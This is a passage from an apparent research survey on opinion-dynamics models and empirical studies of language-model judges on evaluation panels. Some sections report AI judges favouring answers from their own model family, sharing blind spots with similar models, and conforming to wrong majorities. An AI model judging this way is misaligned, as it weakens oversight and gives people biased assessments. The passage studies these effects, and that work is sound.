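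With three equal families, as in the nine-judge panel, any two of them can also move towards the third. If a judge gives a total share c to the other two families, split equally, each round multiplies the gap between any two families by 1 − 1.5c. At c = 0.05, 79% of the gap remains after three rounds and 21% after twenty.

*How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks* (Golub and Jackson, 2008) studies the same effect in large random networks where people link more often to others of their own type. In one example, a person has nine friends of her own type and one of another, so only 10% of the influence on her comes from outside her type. If she doubles her friends to eighteen and two, that share is still 10%, so agreement comes no faster. In the same way, adding judges to every family in a panel would not speed up agreement if c stayed the same.

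The slowdown applies to repeated averaging. Golub and Jackson found that a preference for one's own type does not slow messages that travel by broadcast or by the shortest route through the network. If a judge spots a bug that the others can confirm as soon as they hear of it, that information could cross the panel in one round, even if the judges' scores would take twenty rounds to converge through averaging.

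Family discounts are also more likely than opinion distance to produce the same camps on every item, because they always group models from the same family, provided the families start with different average scores. The value of 0.05 is only an illustration. With a milder discount of c = 0.25, half the gap disappears each round.

### Judges that hold on to their first score

The rules so far let judges forget where they started. In the rule that Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990, each agent keeps a constant pull α towards its first opinion:

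x_i(t+1) = α x_i(0) + (1 − α) × (agent i's weighted average of the current opinions).

Hegselmann and Krause analysed this rule alongside their own in 2002. The rule partly addresses Wedin's complaint that agents in the cutoff model have no estimate of their own to defend. An AI judge that rereads the answer each round and mostly reaches the same view would behave as if it had an estimate of its own.

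Add the anchor to the two-family panel, and let G(t) be the gap between family averages in round t. The anchor brings back a share α of the first gap, while averaging shrinks the current gap as before:

G(t+1) = α G(0) + (1 − α)(1 − 2c) G(t).

The gap stops changing when G(t+1) = G(t). Solving for that value gives

final gap = α / (1 − (1 − α)(1 − 2c)) × first gap.

For α = 0.2 and c = 0.05, this is 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.2 / 0.28, or 71% of the initial gap. Families that start at 8 and 4 end near 7.4 and 4.6, and more rounds don't bring them closer. Judges within a family end much closer together because they give one another's scores so much weight. Two that start a point apart finish 0.2 points apart.

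Neither assumption has this effect alone. With the family discount but no anchor, the gap eventually closes. With the anchor but no discount (c = 0.5), only 20% of the initial gap remains. With both, 71% remains, although each judge puts just a fifth of its weight on its first score.

The two kinds of panel are hard to tell apart early on.

| Round | Gap left with no anchor | Gap left with α = 0.2 |
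|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 73% | 82% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 35% | 72% |
| 20 | 12% | 71% |

An experimenter who can't run twenty rounds can still compare successive gaps. Without an anchor, each gap is 90% of the previous one, whereas with an anchor the ratio rises gradually towards 100%, from 92% in the first round to 95% in the third. Detecting that difference would require averaging over many items, since scores also vary for other reasons.

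The agents still reach consensus if the anchor's pull fades to nothing. *Friedkin-Johnsen Model With Diminishing Competition* (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the pull fades at the same rate for every agent, the group reaches the same consensus as it would with no anchor, only more slowly. If the rates differ, the group can reach a different consensus.

A panel can also reset its anchors by holding several discussions, each starting from the final scores of the previous one. In the two-family example, each complete discussion leaves 71% of the gap it started with, so five in a row leave about 19%. *Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a vote follows each discussion. Agents whose opinions are too far from the median don't change them at all in the next discussion, while the others compromise.

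In their example, one agent starts at 1 and four at 0. Without the votes, the five agents agree on 0.2, their average. With the votes, the lone dissenter holds its position while the others move towards it, and they agree on about 0.71. Showing judges the panel's median between discussions could therefore pull the result towards the most stubborn outlier, if being far from the median made judges less willing to change their scores.

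Studies that fit these rules to language models disagree about the anchor, the weight on a model's first opinion. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found the Friedkin-Johnsen rule largely consistent with how models' opinions moved, except for Mistral Large. Probine and colleagues found that the anchor never exceeded 0.04 in their fits, and that favouring similar opinions barely improved the predictions. A pull towards an opinion built into the model mattered much more. Even an anchor of 0.04 would leave 29% of the gap at c = 0.05.

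Families can also stay apart because each has its own built-in opinion. The formula for the final gap still holds if the difference between the built-in opinions replaces the first gap. With a pull of 0.3 and c = 0.05, the families end up 81% as far apart as their built-in opinions, even if their first scores were identical. Applying the formula to different families is an extension, since Probine and colleagues ran discussions among copies of a single model.

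### Judges that move away from one another

In all these rules, other judges either pull a judge closer or have no effect on it. Under repulsion, a judge moves away from opinions it rejects. An AI judge would show repulsion if it raised its score because a model it distrusted had given a low one. In the two-family calculation, repulsion gives the other family a negative weight, −c, so the gap between the families grows by a factor of 1 + 2c each round. With c = 0.05 and families starting at 8 and 4 on a ten-point scale, the upper family would reach the top in the eighth round.

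*When Intuition Fails* (Liu, Mäs and colleagues, 2023) combines repulsion with bounded confidence. In its model, agents have fixed friends and foes. Friends' opinions move closer if they differ by no more than a trust threshold, and foes' opinions move apart if they differ by more than a repulsion threshold. In all other cases, they don't influence each other.

The simplest example has ten agents, A to J, in a ring. Five start in the lower half of the scale and five in the upper half. All neighbours are friends except A and J, who are foes, and foes repel each other when they are more than 0.5 apart on the scale.

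- With a trust threshold of 0.15, the agents form three separate camps and no one repels anyone.
- With a threshold of 0.3, A trusts its neighbour B enough to join B's camp. This takes A more than 0.5 away from J, so the two start to repel each other. Each drags its friends along until the groups sit at opposite ends of the scale.
- With a threshold of 0.5, the two groups influence each other from the start through a friendly link at the other end of the ring, and everyone agrees.

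Increasing trust therefore first split the group and then united it. Results were more mixed when starting opinions were random. Of 500 such runs with the middle threshold, 45% ended with two equal camps at the extremes and fewer than 5% ended in consensus. Adding friendships also had mixed effects. With the middle threshold, the group polarised when each agent had two neighbours, agreed when each had four, and polarised again when each had six.

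*Job Done?*, a companion paper (Liu, Mäs and colleagues, 2023), reports that weakening repulsion can also increase polarisation, and that adding hostile relationships can reduce it. Trying to unite a panel by making its judges slightly more trusting could therefore polarise it further if some of them repel each other.

The evidence for repulsion among people is mixed, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In a panel, one sign of repulsion would be scores that move above the highest or below the lowest first score, which averaging cannot produce, with or without an anchor to the first score. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports discussions in which some model families left the initial range, but a built-in opinion outside that range would have the same effect. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by showing a judge the same opposing score under different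 names, since only repulsion from a distrusted family should depend on the name.

### Which assumptions produce lasting camps

The table sorts the rules by how a panel that starts out divided would end up. "Quick" means within about three rounds.

| How judges treat one another | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for everyone | Quick agreement | One round |
| Cutoff, with all first scores within ε of one another | Quick agreement | One round |
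| Weight falls gently with distance | Quick agreement | Three rounds for a gap of 0.55 at γ = 2 |
| Weight falls steeply but never reaches zero | Slow agreement | 32 rounds at γ = 10, about 2,900 at γ = 20 |
| Cutoff with rare random exceptions | Slow agreement | First contact between two camps after about 42 rounds at β = 0.001 |
| Fixed family discount, no anchor | Slow agreement | 73% of the gap left after three rounds, 12% after twenty, at c = 0.05 |
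| Anchor that fades equally for every judge | Slow agreement | Speed depends on how fast the anchor fades |
| Weight reaches zero, and a gap between scores exceeds the range of trust | Lasting camps | Three judges at 0.20 and four at 0.75 |
| No weight at all for other families | Lasting camps | The whole gap remains |
| Fixed family discount with a constant anchor | Lasting camps | 71% of the gap remains at α = 0.2 and c = 0.05 |
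| Rare exceptions plus occasional random replacement | Lasting camps with changing members | 1,000 agents, 10% replacement per round |
| Attraction to friends and repulsion from foes | Extreme camps, moderate camps or agreement | Ten agents, depending on the trust threshold |

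## When agents share evidence but mistrust those who disagree

In the models discussed so far, agents learn only from one another's opinions. AI judges can sometimes check an answer, for example by running the code they are grading. A judge that has seen a test fail should be less likely to stay in a mistaken camp. Whether evidence prevents lasting camps depends on which agents keep looking for it and how much they trust reports from agents that disagree with them.

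### Averaging with a pull towards the truth

Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, added the correct answer, T, to their averaging rule:

x_i(t+1) = αT + (1 − α) × (average of all opinions within ε of agent i's).

The Friedkin-Johnsen anchor pulled agents back to their first opinions, but here the pull α is towards the truth, T. Agents don't know T, and the pull represents what they learn by observing or testing the world. An agent with α = 0 learns only from others.

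Under the paper's "Funnel theorem", the whole group reaches the truth under fairly weak conditions if every agent is pulled toward it, however slightly. The seven judges with ε = 0.2 settled in camps at 0.20 and 0.75. If the right score is 0.7 and α is now 0.1 for all of them, every judge moves a tenth of the way to 0.7 each round, so the gap between the camps also shrinks by a tenth. After ten rounds the gap is below 0.2 and the camps merge. After five rounds it is still 0.32, so a short debate would end with the panel divided.

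Larger groups behave similarly. In Douven and Hegselmann's *Mis- and Disinformation in a Bounded Confidence Model* (2021), 50 agents with random initial opinions converge almost completely on a truth of 0.7 within 25 rounds. This happens even in a run where agents give their peers nine times as much weight as the evidence (α = 0.1) and listen only to peers whose opinions are within 0.05 of their own (ε = 0.05).

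Kurz and Rambau (2014), in *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics*, proved that if only some agents are pulled toward the truth, those agents still reach it, but the others may not. For example, if only the four judges at 0.75 can check the answer, they move to 0.7 and the three at 0.20 stay where they are.

A single informed agent can sometimes lead the rest, as Hegselmann and Krause also showed. Suppose that only one of the three judges at 0.20 can check the answer. With α = 0.1, it stays within 0.05 of its two companions and brings them with it, though at first the group covers only a thirtieth of the remaining distance each round. With α = 0.5, it jumps to 0.45 in the first round, which is too far away for its companions to take it into account, so they stay at 0.20 permanently. A judge with strong evidence can therefore lose its followers by changing its score too fast.

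Progress towards the truth need not be steady either. Kurz and Rambau give an example in which an informed agent comes very close to the truth until an uninformed one falls within its confidence bound and pulls it away again. The informed agent eventually gets there, but α, ε and the size of the group alone do not determine how long it takes.

Real evidence is also noisy. In *Extending the Hegselmann–Krause Model III*, Riegler and Douven (2009) simulated agents whose evidence contained random errors. Groups that gave more weight to one another ended up closer to the truth on average, because independent errors partly cancel when averaged. Groups that relied more on evidence got moderately close sooner. Giving some agents more influence made no significant difference to speed or accuracy, even when one subgroup had much less noisy evidence than the rest.

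### A choice between two options

In the averaging model, evidence keeps moving an agent's beliefs towards the truth, whatever the agent currently believes. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, object that scientists can give up on a true theory and then stop collecting the evidence that would change their minds. They base their model on a problem where this can happen.

Agents choose between two options. They all know that option A succeeds half the time. They also know that option B succeeds slightly more or slightly less often, but not which. B is in fact better. For AI judges, A could be a standard way of finding bugs and B a new one. Each agent starts with a random credence, the probability it assigns to B being better. In each round, agents with a credence above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times, and the others use A. Then all agents share their results.

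Trying A reveals nothing new, since its success rate is already known. If every agent's credence falls below 0.5, nobody tries B again and the group stays wrong. When agents trust all results equally and update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, they always end up agreeing. They usually agree on B, but unlucky early results can lead them all to settle on A.

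O'Connor and Weatherall then let agents doubt results from peers whose credences differ from their own. The doubt concerns the source of a result, whichever option the result favours. An agent that doubts a report can't simply apply Bayes' rule, which treats evidence as certain. It uses a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey instead. If H is the hypothesis that B is better and E is the reported result, then

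new P(H) = P(H given E) × new P(E) + P(H given not E) × (1 − new P(E)).

The agent works out what it would believe if the report were true and what it would believe if it were false, then weights the two by how far it believes the report. That belief depends on d, the distance between the two agents' credences:

new P(E) = 1 − d·m·(1 − P(E)), or 0 if this is negative.

P(E) is how likely the agent thought the result was before hearing of it, and m sets how quickly mistrust grows with distance. Putting this formula into Jeffrey's rule gives a simpler one, which holds until new P(E) reaches 0:

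change in credence = (1 − d·m) × (change under full trust).

With m = 2, a report from a peer 0.3 away has 40% of its full effect. A report from a peer at d = 1/m, which is 0.5 here, has no effect. Beyond that distance there is a backfire effect, in which evidence for B makes the agent think worse of B. O'Connor and Weatherall also ran a version without the backfire effect, in which agents ignore any report from further away than 1/m.

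Suppose B succeeds 60% of the time if it is better and 40% if it is worse. An agent with a credence of 0.30 hears that a peer succeeded with B in seven of ten tries. If the agent fully trusted the peer, its credence would rise to 0.68. The table shows the results for m = 2.

| Peer's credence | Distance | New credence, no backfire | New credence, with backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
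| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

The backfire is small here because of the floor at 0. An agent certain that the peer did not get exactly seven successes still has ten other possible results to consider, many of which are compatible with B being better.

Without backfire, 1/m works like the confidence bound in the averaging model, except that trust fades steadily up to that distance.

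The first row of the table also shows how a gap can grow while both agents move in the right direction. The peer trusts its own result completely, so its credence rises from 0.60 to 0.88, while the listener's rises only from 0.30 to 0.45. The gap between them grows from 0.30 to 0.43, so the peer's next report will have just 14% of its full effect on the listener.

Trust of this kind also makes the order of reports matter. Suppose an agent at 0.40 hears from two peers, both at 0.70. One reports seven successes in ten trials and the other reports three, which would cancel out under full trust. With m = 2, and trust recalculated after each report, the agent ends at 0.30 if the good result comes first and at 0.35 if the bad one does. The bad result counts for more in both cases, because hearing the good result first moves the agent closer to its peers and makes it give the bad result more weight,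 while hearing the bad result first moves it further away and makes it give the good result less.

### How often the group splits

O'Connor and Weatherall simulated groups of 2 to 20 agents in which every agent saw everyone's results. They varied m from 0 to 3, B's success rate from 0.501 to 0.8, and the number of trials per round from 1 to 100, with 1,000 runs for each combination. Across all the settings without backfire, 40% of runs ended with everyone correctly preferring B, 10% with everyone wrongly preferring A, and 50% in a permanent split. They point out that these shares depend on which settings they ran. A run counted as a split even if it had only one lasting dissenter.

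When a split was permanent, one faction had credences above 0.99 and the other had credences of 0.5 or less, too far from the first to be influenced by it. Splits became more common as m rose, and slightly more common in larger groups, which are more likely to include a strong sceptic from the start. They became less common when B was clearly better, because strong evidence could persuade doubters before the gap in credences grew too large. But when m was high enough, almost every run still ended in a split.

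A split can be permanent only if some agents have no influence on others. Credences can't differ by more than 1, so with m = 1 or less everyone still has some influence and the group eventually agrees. With m = 1.1, an agent at 0.04 can permanently ignore one at 0.99. O'Connor and Weatherall tried other formulas for trust and found the same condition. As with the gradual discounts in the averaging models, agreement can take a long time even when it is guaranteed. At m = 1 it took two to three times as long as with full trust, and meanwhile part of the group could be nearly certain of B while the rest still preferred A.

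More mistrust also left more agents with the wrong belief. Only the agents that prefer B produce evidence about it, and the sceptics trust those agents least. With backfire, the sceptics' credences fell below 0.01, splits were slightly more common, and more agents usually ended up wrong.

O'Connor and Weatherall suggest, as one remedy for divided sciences, a review by a neutral group that both sides might trust more than they trust each other. In their model, this could work only while the neutral group's view stayed between those of the two sides. With m = 2, a sceptic at 0.10 ignores a believer at 0.99, but a report from a mediator at 0.55 has a tenth of its full effect on the sceptic. If the mediator's own evidence raises its view above 0.60, the sceptic ignores it too.

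### Factions across unrelated questions

In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor tested whether such splits can grow into factions. They gave each agent two unrelated problems of this kind and let trust depend on both at once. The distance between two agents is now

d = √((difference on problem 1)² + (difference on problem 2)²).

Suppose two agents both have a credence of 0.6 on problem 2, but their credences on problem 1 are 0.9 and 0.2. If trust depended only on problem 2, they would fully trust each other's evidence about it. But their combined distance d is 0.7, so at m = 2 they ignore each other's evidence on both problems. Agents that agree on one problem therefore keep learning from the same peers about the other, and their beliefs about it tend to develop together.

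Weatherall and O'Connor ran each combination of settings 1,024 times. When groups split on both problems, agents' beliefs about the two were always more strongly correlated than in comparison runs where agents set their trust separately for each problem. The agents started with random beliefs and had no shared ideology or interests. Common training could also make AI judges' beliefs correlate, but the simulations show that beliefs can correlate without it.

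With two problems, the greatest possible distance between agents is √2, or about 1.41. If m is at most 1/√2, or about 0.71, everyone therefore keeps some influence on everyone else, and the group eventually agrees on both problems. The limit is 1 for a single problem and 1/√3, or about 0.58, for three. Adding a problem allows agents to be farther apart, so the same m produces more splits. The simulations with three problems again showed more correlation than the comparison runs, though usually by a smaller margin.

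The correlation was strongest at moderate values of m. When mistrust was very high, groups tended to split into four camps, one for each combination of right and wrong beliefs on the two problems. The correlation then fell, even though no camp trusted another. An experimenter who measured only the correlation between judges' errors on two topics could miss such factions.

Higher m also meant fewer true beliefs on average, mainly because splits became more common and the mistaken side of each split grew, approaching half of the group. Runs in which everyone agreed on the wrong option did not become much more common.

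In another version, half the agents started out certain that B was better on problem 1, and half were certain that it was worse. Neither side ever changed its mind, so these beliefs can also represent a fixed identity. When the agents split on the second problem, they tended to divide along the same lines. Which side ended up right was a matter of chance, since nothing about the identity favoured either answer.

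This version is the closest to a panel that discounts by model family. Agents on opposite sides are always at least 1 apart, so at m = 0.8 a report from the other side has at most 20% of its full effect, even when both agents have the same credence on the new problem. At m = 1 or more, the report has no effect. Two model families that start with the same views on a topic could come to disagree about it just because their early test results differed by chance.

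Adding topics would have the opposite effect if agents used a different rule for trust. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that agents could judge a peer by the topic on which the two agree most. Each new topic would then be another chance to find common ground and could never reduce trust. It would take experiments to learn which rule, if either, AI judges follow.

### When mistrust helps

Mistrust slows learning, which can keep a group from settling too early on an error. If everyone believes a run of unlucky results from B, they may all abandon it at once. Agents who doubt those results keep trying B and may discover that it is better. In Weatherall and O'Connor's runs with a prior division, the share of true beliefs rose slightly as m went from 0 to 1/√2, then fell at higher values.

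Fazelpour and Steel, in *Diversity, Trust and Conformity*, found a larger benefit in a related model. They divided agents into two groups of equal ability, and each agent multiplied the weight of all data from the other group by a trust factor w, whatever the agents believed. The two options were hard to tell apart, with success rates of 0.500 and 0.501. A run counted as a success if every agent preferred the better option after 3,000 rounds, each with 1,000 trials per agent.

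When everyone saw everyone's data, full trust (w = 1) did worse than w = 0.025 or w = 0.0125. Only the lowest value compared, w = 0.005, did worse than full trust. Mistrust helped most when the two groups were about the same size. In sparser networks, where bad results already spread slowly, mistrust helped little, and at low w it did a lot of harm.

A judging panel usually resembles the fully connected case, but it has far less time and evidence. Groups of ten with w = 0.1 overtook fully trusting groups in under 200 rounds, while groups with w = 0.001 were still behind after 20,000. An AI debate of three to five rounds is unlikely to last long enough to make up for the slower learning. A benefit is more plausible for judges that work on the same kind of problem for months and keep sharing test results.

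Dividing a group can also weaken conformity, where agents give up their own answer for the one their peers give. In a second simulation, Fazelpour and Steel had each agent choose the option with the highest value of

(1 − κ) × estimated success rate + κ × (members of its own group choosing that option / everyone it can see, including itself).

The parameter κ measures how strongly an agent prefers to conform. Suppose an agent estimates success rates of 0.51 for B and 0.50 for A, and it alone chose B in the last round. In a uniform group of ten, it switches to A if κ is above about 0.012. If five of the ten belong to another subgroup, it doesn't try to match their choices, and it switches only if κ is above about 0.032. In the simulations, mixed groups did better than uniform ones when κ was small. They did worse when κ was larger, because each subgroup tended to settle on its own answer.

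Agents can also reject evidence because of its content, whoever reports it. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, study confirmation bias, the tendency to trust information that fits one's beliefs and resist information that doesn't. In simulations, this bias has similar effects to mistrust. If agents are merely less likely to accept results they find surprising, the group takes longer to agree but is more often right. If they reject every result below some level of plausibility, groups split and fewer agents end up with true beliefs.

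All these simulations assume that agents report real, unbiased results, so ignoring a peer always discards good evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall discuss a 2015 model by Holman and Bruner in which one agent's results are biased towards the worse option, and the group does better if agents can learn to give less weight to unreliable sources. O'Connor and Weatherall also suggest mistrusting sources whose results persistently differ from most others, whatever those sources believe. This rule would catch an AI judge with a faulty testing tool, but it would also penalise a judge that had the only working tool in the group.

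### What AI judges would need for these models to apply

The research above concerns simulated agents and, by extension, human scientists, so applying it to AI judges is an inference. The most important requirement for applying it is that judges can gather new evidence, for example by running a program on new inputs or looking up a cited source. Rereading the same answer may reveal a missed detail, but it doesn't produce new data, as trying option B again does for the agents. If judges can only reread, the averaging models without a pull to the truth are probably a better guide.

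The evidence also has to be at least partly independent. Two agents that each try B ten times provide twenty trials between them, but two judges that run the same test on the same program get the same output. The second run mainly confirms that the first judge reported the output correctly, so the second judge would have to write a different test to add evidence.

That confirmation can still matter in a mistrustful panel because an agent trusts its own results completely. A judge that reruns a peer's failing test doesn't have to decide whether to believe the peer. The sceptics in the simulations never do this because they test only the option they already prefer. If they had to try B every round, then in the version without backfire their own results would eventually convince them that B is better, however little they trusted anyone else. Requiring every judge to run the tests, even those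 already sure of their verdict, would therefore remove the main cause of lasting error in these simulations. This works only for claims that a judge can test, and judges often can't test the quality of an essay.

The agents also know one another's credences and remember everything they have learned. AI judges in a panel might see only verdicts and reasons, and have to guess their peers' confidence from these. Many panels also keep no memory of earlier items, so their judges can't build up the shared beliefs that turn a split on one question into a faction across several, unless they already share those beliefs from training.

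## Whether language models discount judgments from dissimilar models

The lasting camps in the last three sections depend on agents that give little or no weight to peers unlike themselves. Whether language models do this is an empirical question, and three kinds of evidence about it are easy to confuse. A judge may prefer answers written by similar models, which biases its grades even when it works alone. A judge may defer more to verdicts from similar peers, which is what discounting means here. Or the panel's designer may give some judges more weight, regardless of how the judges themselves would weigh each other's verdicts. Preferring similar models' answers doesn't imply discounting, because a judge that overrates essays by its own model family might still change its verdict whenever the rest of the panel disagrees.

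### Preferring similar models' answers

Earlier studies found that AI judges favour their own outputs, so some leaderboards leave the judge out of the ranking. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges also favour other models that resemble them. They defined resemblance as overlap in mistakes, regardless of who developed the models.

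Raw agreement is a poor measure of this overlap. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and err independently, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore built a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

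Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Two models that choose different wrong options therefore count as disagreeing. If m_1 and m_2 are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has k options, then

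expected agreement = m_1·m_2 + (1 − m_1)(1 − m_2)/(k − 1).

Suppose both averages are 0.7 and there are four options. Expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is 0.12/0.48 = 0.25. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 is the maximum.

Nine judges then marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard exam questions as right or wrong, without a reference answer. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects ability, because capable models resemble capable judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama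 model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the Qwen model 41%.

Without a reference answer, a judge has to rely on its own sense of what is correct, so it will accept a wrong answer from any model that makes the same mistake. Hiding the models' names would not remove this shared blind spot, because it doesn't depend on the judge recognising which model wrote the answer.

Measures of family preference need a similar correction for quality, since a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families make 9,312 choices between pairs of answers from those families. No judge assessed its own output. When the researchers compared how often each judge favored its own family with how often it favored the others, the Qwen judge looked strongly biased and the Yi judge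 looked unbiased. But the full panel rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest.

Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges on the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three. Qwen and Yi each gained 7.6 points from their own judge, Gemma gained 8.4 and Llama gained 3.4, for an average of 6.7. The effect did not shrink when the researchers accounted for human preferences between the answers.

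Familiar wording may explain much of the judges' preference for their own family. On average, judges assigned each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability when the text came from their own family. Adding this probability to the statistical model cut the estimated family preference by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that familiarity causes the preference. The judges also changed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. Awuni and colleagues counted these pairs as ties, which may have hidden some family preference.

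All these judges are from 2024 model generations. There is less evidence on newer ones, but it points the same way. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks that tested models including Claude Opus 4.6, analysed 7,489 verdicts. After allowing for strict judges and weak responders, it found that judges were modestly less likely to call a response from their own model family unacceptable. The effect did not substantially change how the models compared. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a comparison like that of Awuni and colleagues and found gains of 3.8 points for Gemma and 2.6 for Llama.

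Judges can also favor models from other families. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from rival developers, strongly favored each other's image captions. The study could not establish whether shared training data or similar designs were responsible, because the developers don't disclose enough about either.

### Yielding to peers from the same family

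*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) comes closest to measuring discounting directly. Twelve open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from nine sets, ranging from comparing line lengths to logic puzzles. Whenever a model got a question right on its own, the researchers asked it again in a fresh conversation that included the answers of seven scripted peers, who all chose the same wrong option and gave no reasons. Conformity is the share of these trials in which the model switched to the peers' answer.

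With unlabelled peers, conformity averaged 13.3%. In the family trials, the prompt for a Qwen model, for example, labelled some participants as Qwen models like itself and others as GPT models. In some trials, one of the seven peers was an "ally" that gave the correct answer.

| Wrong majority | When the model answers | No ally | Ally from own family | Ally labelled GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own family | At once | 16.4% | 15.5% | 21.6% |
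| GPT | At once | 6.9% | 3.2% | 7.1% |
| Own family | After reasoning | 8.1% | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| GPT | After reasoning | 4.7% | 3.3% | 4.9% |

The evidence that models discount judgments from other families is stronger than the evidence that they favor their own. Labelling the majority as GPT reduced conformity by a statistically significant 6.4 points, while labelling it as the model's own family raised conformity by 3.1 points, which was not significant. Ten of the 12 models did conform more under the own-family label, and the increase becomes significant if Llama-3.2-3B is excluded. That model was unusually conformist and became less so under every label, but excluding a model after seeing its results is a weak basis for a conclusion.

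The label itself seems to matter more than the lineage it indicates. When Soffer and colleagues assigned models to a meaningless "Group Blue", conformity to a Blue majority was also 16.4%, and conformity to a "Group Green" majority fell to 4.2%, lower than for GPT. Models did not significantly discount peers labelled as human. A claimed credential had a larger effect than family. Conformity rose to 23.5% when the prompt described both the model and the wrong majority as certified for safety.

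Surprisingly, conformity rose from 16.4% to 21.6% when six peers from the model's own family were wrong and a lone peer labelled GPT was right. A correct ally made little difference when it came from the same family or when no peers were labelled. The correct outsider seems to have pushed models towards the wrong answer, which resembles the repulsion in the ring of friends and foes. On a panel drawn from several families, the only judge to notice a bug could make the others more confident that there isn't one.

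Most of these effects shrank below significance when the models reasoned before answering. Conformity to unlabelled peers halved to 6.7%, and the correct outsider no longer strengthened a wrong majority by much. An ally from the model's own family still significantly helped it resist a wrong majority of outsiders. Conformity was 4.7% with a GPT majority and 8.1% with a same-family one, so reasoning may have reduced the discount without removing it, but neither figure differed significantly from the 6.7% for unlabelled peers.

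The experiment's design limits how far these results apply to panels. GPT was the outsider in every family trial, so the experiment can't separate a discount for other families from a discount for GPT. The researchers supplied the labels, whereas a judge on an anonymous panel would have to infer them from style. There was only one exchange, and the peers could not reply. The peers were also nearly always wrong, so ignoring them improved accuracy, but a judge that discounted outsiders on a real panel would also give less weight to their correct verdicts.

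In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed the markers that tell an agent which earlier answer was its own and which came from a peer, so the agent could not weight the two differently based on identity. Before that change, agents in the debates followed peers uncritically far more often than they clung to their own answers. The judges in Shu's experiment, which also saw no names, mostly came to agree too.

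Some newer judges may be harder to sway. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five language-model judges from 2026 and found that none showed bandwagon bias, a shift towards whatever a majority supposedly prefers. But *Chain-of-Models* (2026) found that none of its nine models resisted all four kinds of misleading cue, one of which was bandwagon pressure. Peers in a real debate also give reasons, which may persuade a judge that a majority alone wouldn't sway.

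### Favouring similar personas

Other experiments define similarity by personas assigned in the prompt. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) told a model to act as, say, a software engineer, and showed it conflicting answers from two peers. One peer had a similar persona, such as a data scientist, and the other a dissimilar one, such as an artist. They generated personas at six levels of similarity, from 0 to 1, to test whether trust falls gradually or drops at a threshold.

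The table shows GPT-4o's results on a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The gap is the similar peer's similarity minus the dissimilar peer's. The second column shows how much more often GPT-4o adopted the similar peer's answer than the dissimilar peer's when both were wrong.

| Gap in similarity | Preference for the similar peer | Accuracy, both peers wrong | Accuracy, dissimilar peer right | Accuracy, similar peer right |
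|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.3 points | 60.5% | 71.9% | 72.9% |
| 0.4 | 5.1 points | 67.8% | 70.0% | 78.4% |
| 0.6 | 12.9 points | 62.0% | 65.6% | 80.8% |
| 0.8 | 17.6 points | 58.8% | 65.3% | 82.9% |
| 1.0 | 20.8 points | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |

The preference grows gradually with the gap. It also mostly rises for the other models and question sets, though less smoothly. At the largest gap, a correct answer from the similar peer raised accuracy by 34 points compared with when both peers were wrong, while a correct answer from the dissimilar peer raised it by only 5.

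The discount was much smaller when a model heard from one peer at a time. In that setting, GPT-4o adopted a similar peer's wrong answer 38.3% of the time and a dissimilar peer's 30.8% of the time, or about 80% as often. Across all three models and six question sets, this ratio ranged from 75% to 98%. Similarity therefore seems to matter most when a model has to choose between two peers that contradict each other, as a judge on a divided panel does.

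The preference was stronger in subjects that GPT-4o found harder, and it persisted when dissimilar peers outnumbered similar ones three to one. Hiding the peers' personas brought it close to zero, and an instruction to ignore identity also reduced it substantially.

However, personas may not be a good stand-in for lineage. A model told to act as an engineer may side with other technical people because that is part of the role. Soffer and colleagues avoided this problem in their family trials by telling each model its true family.

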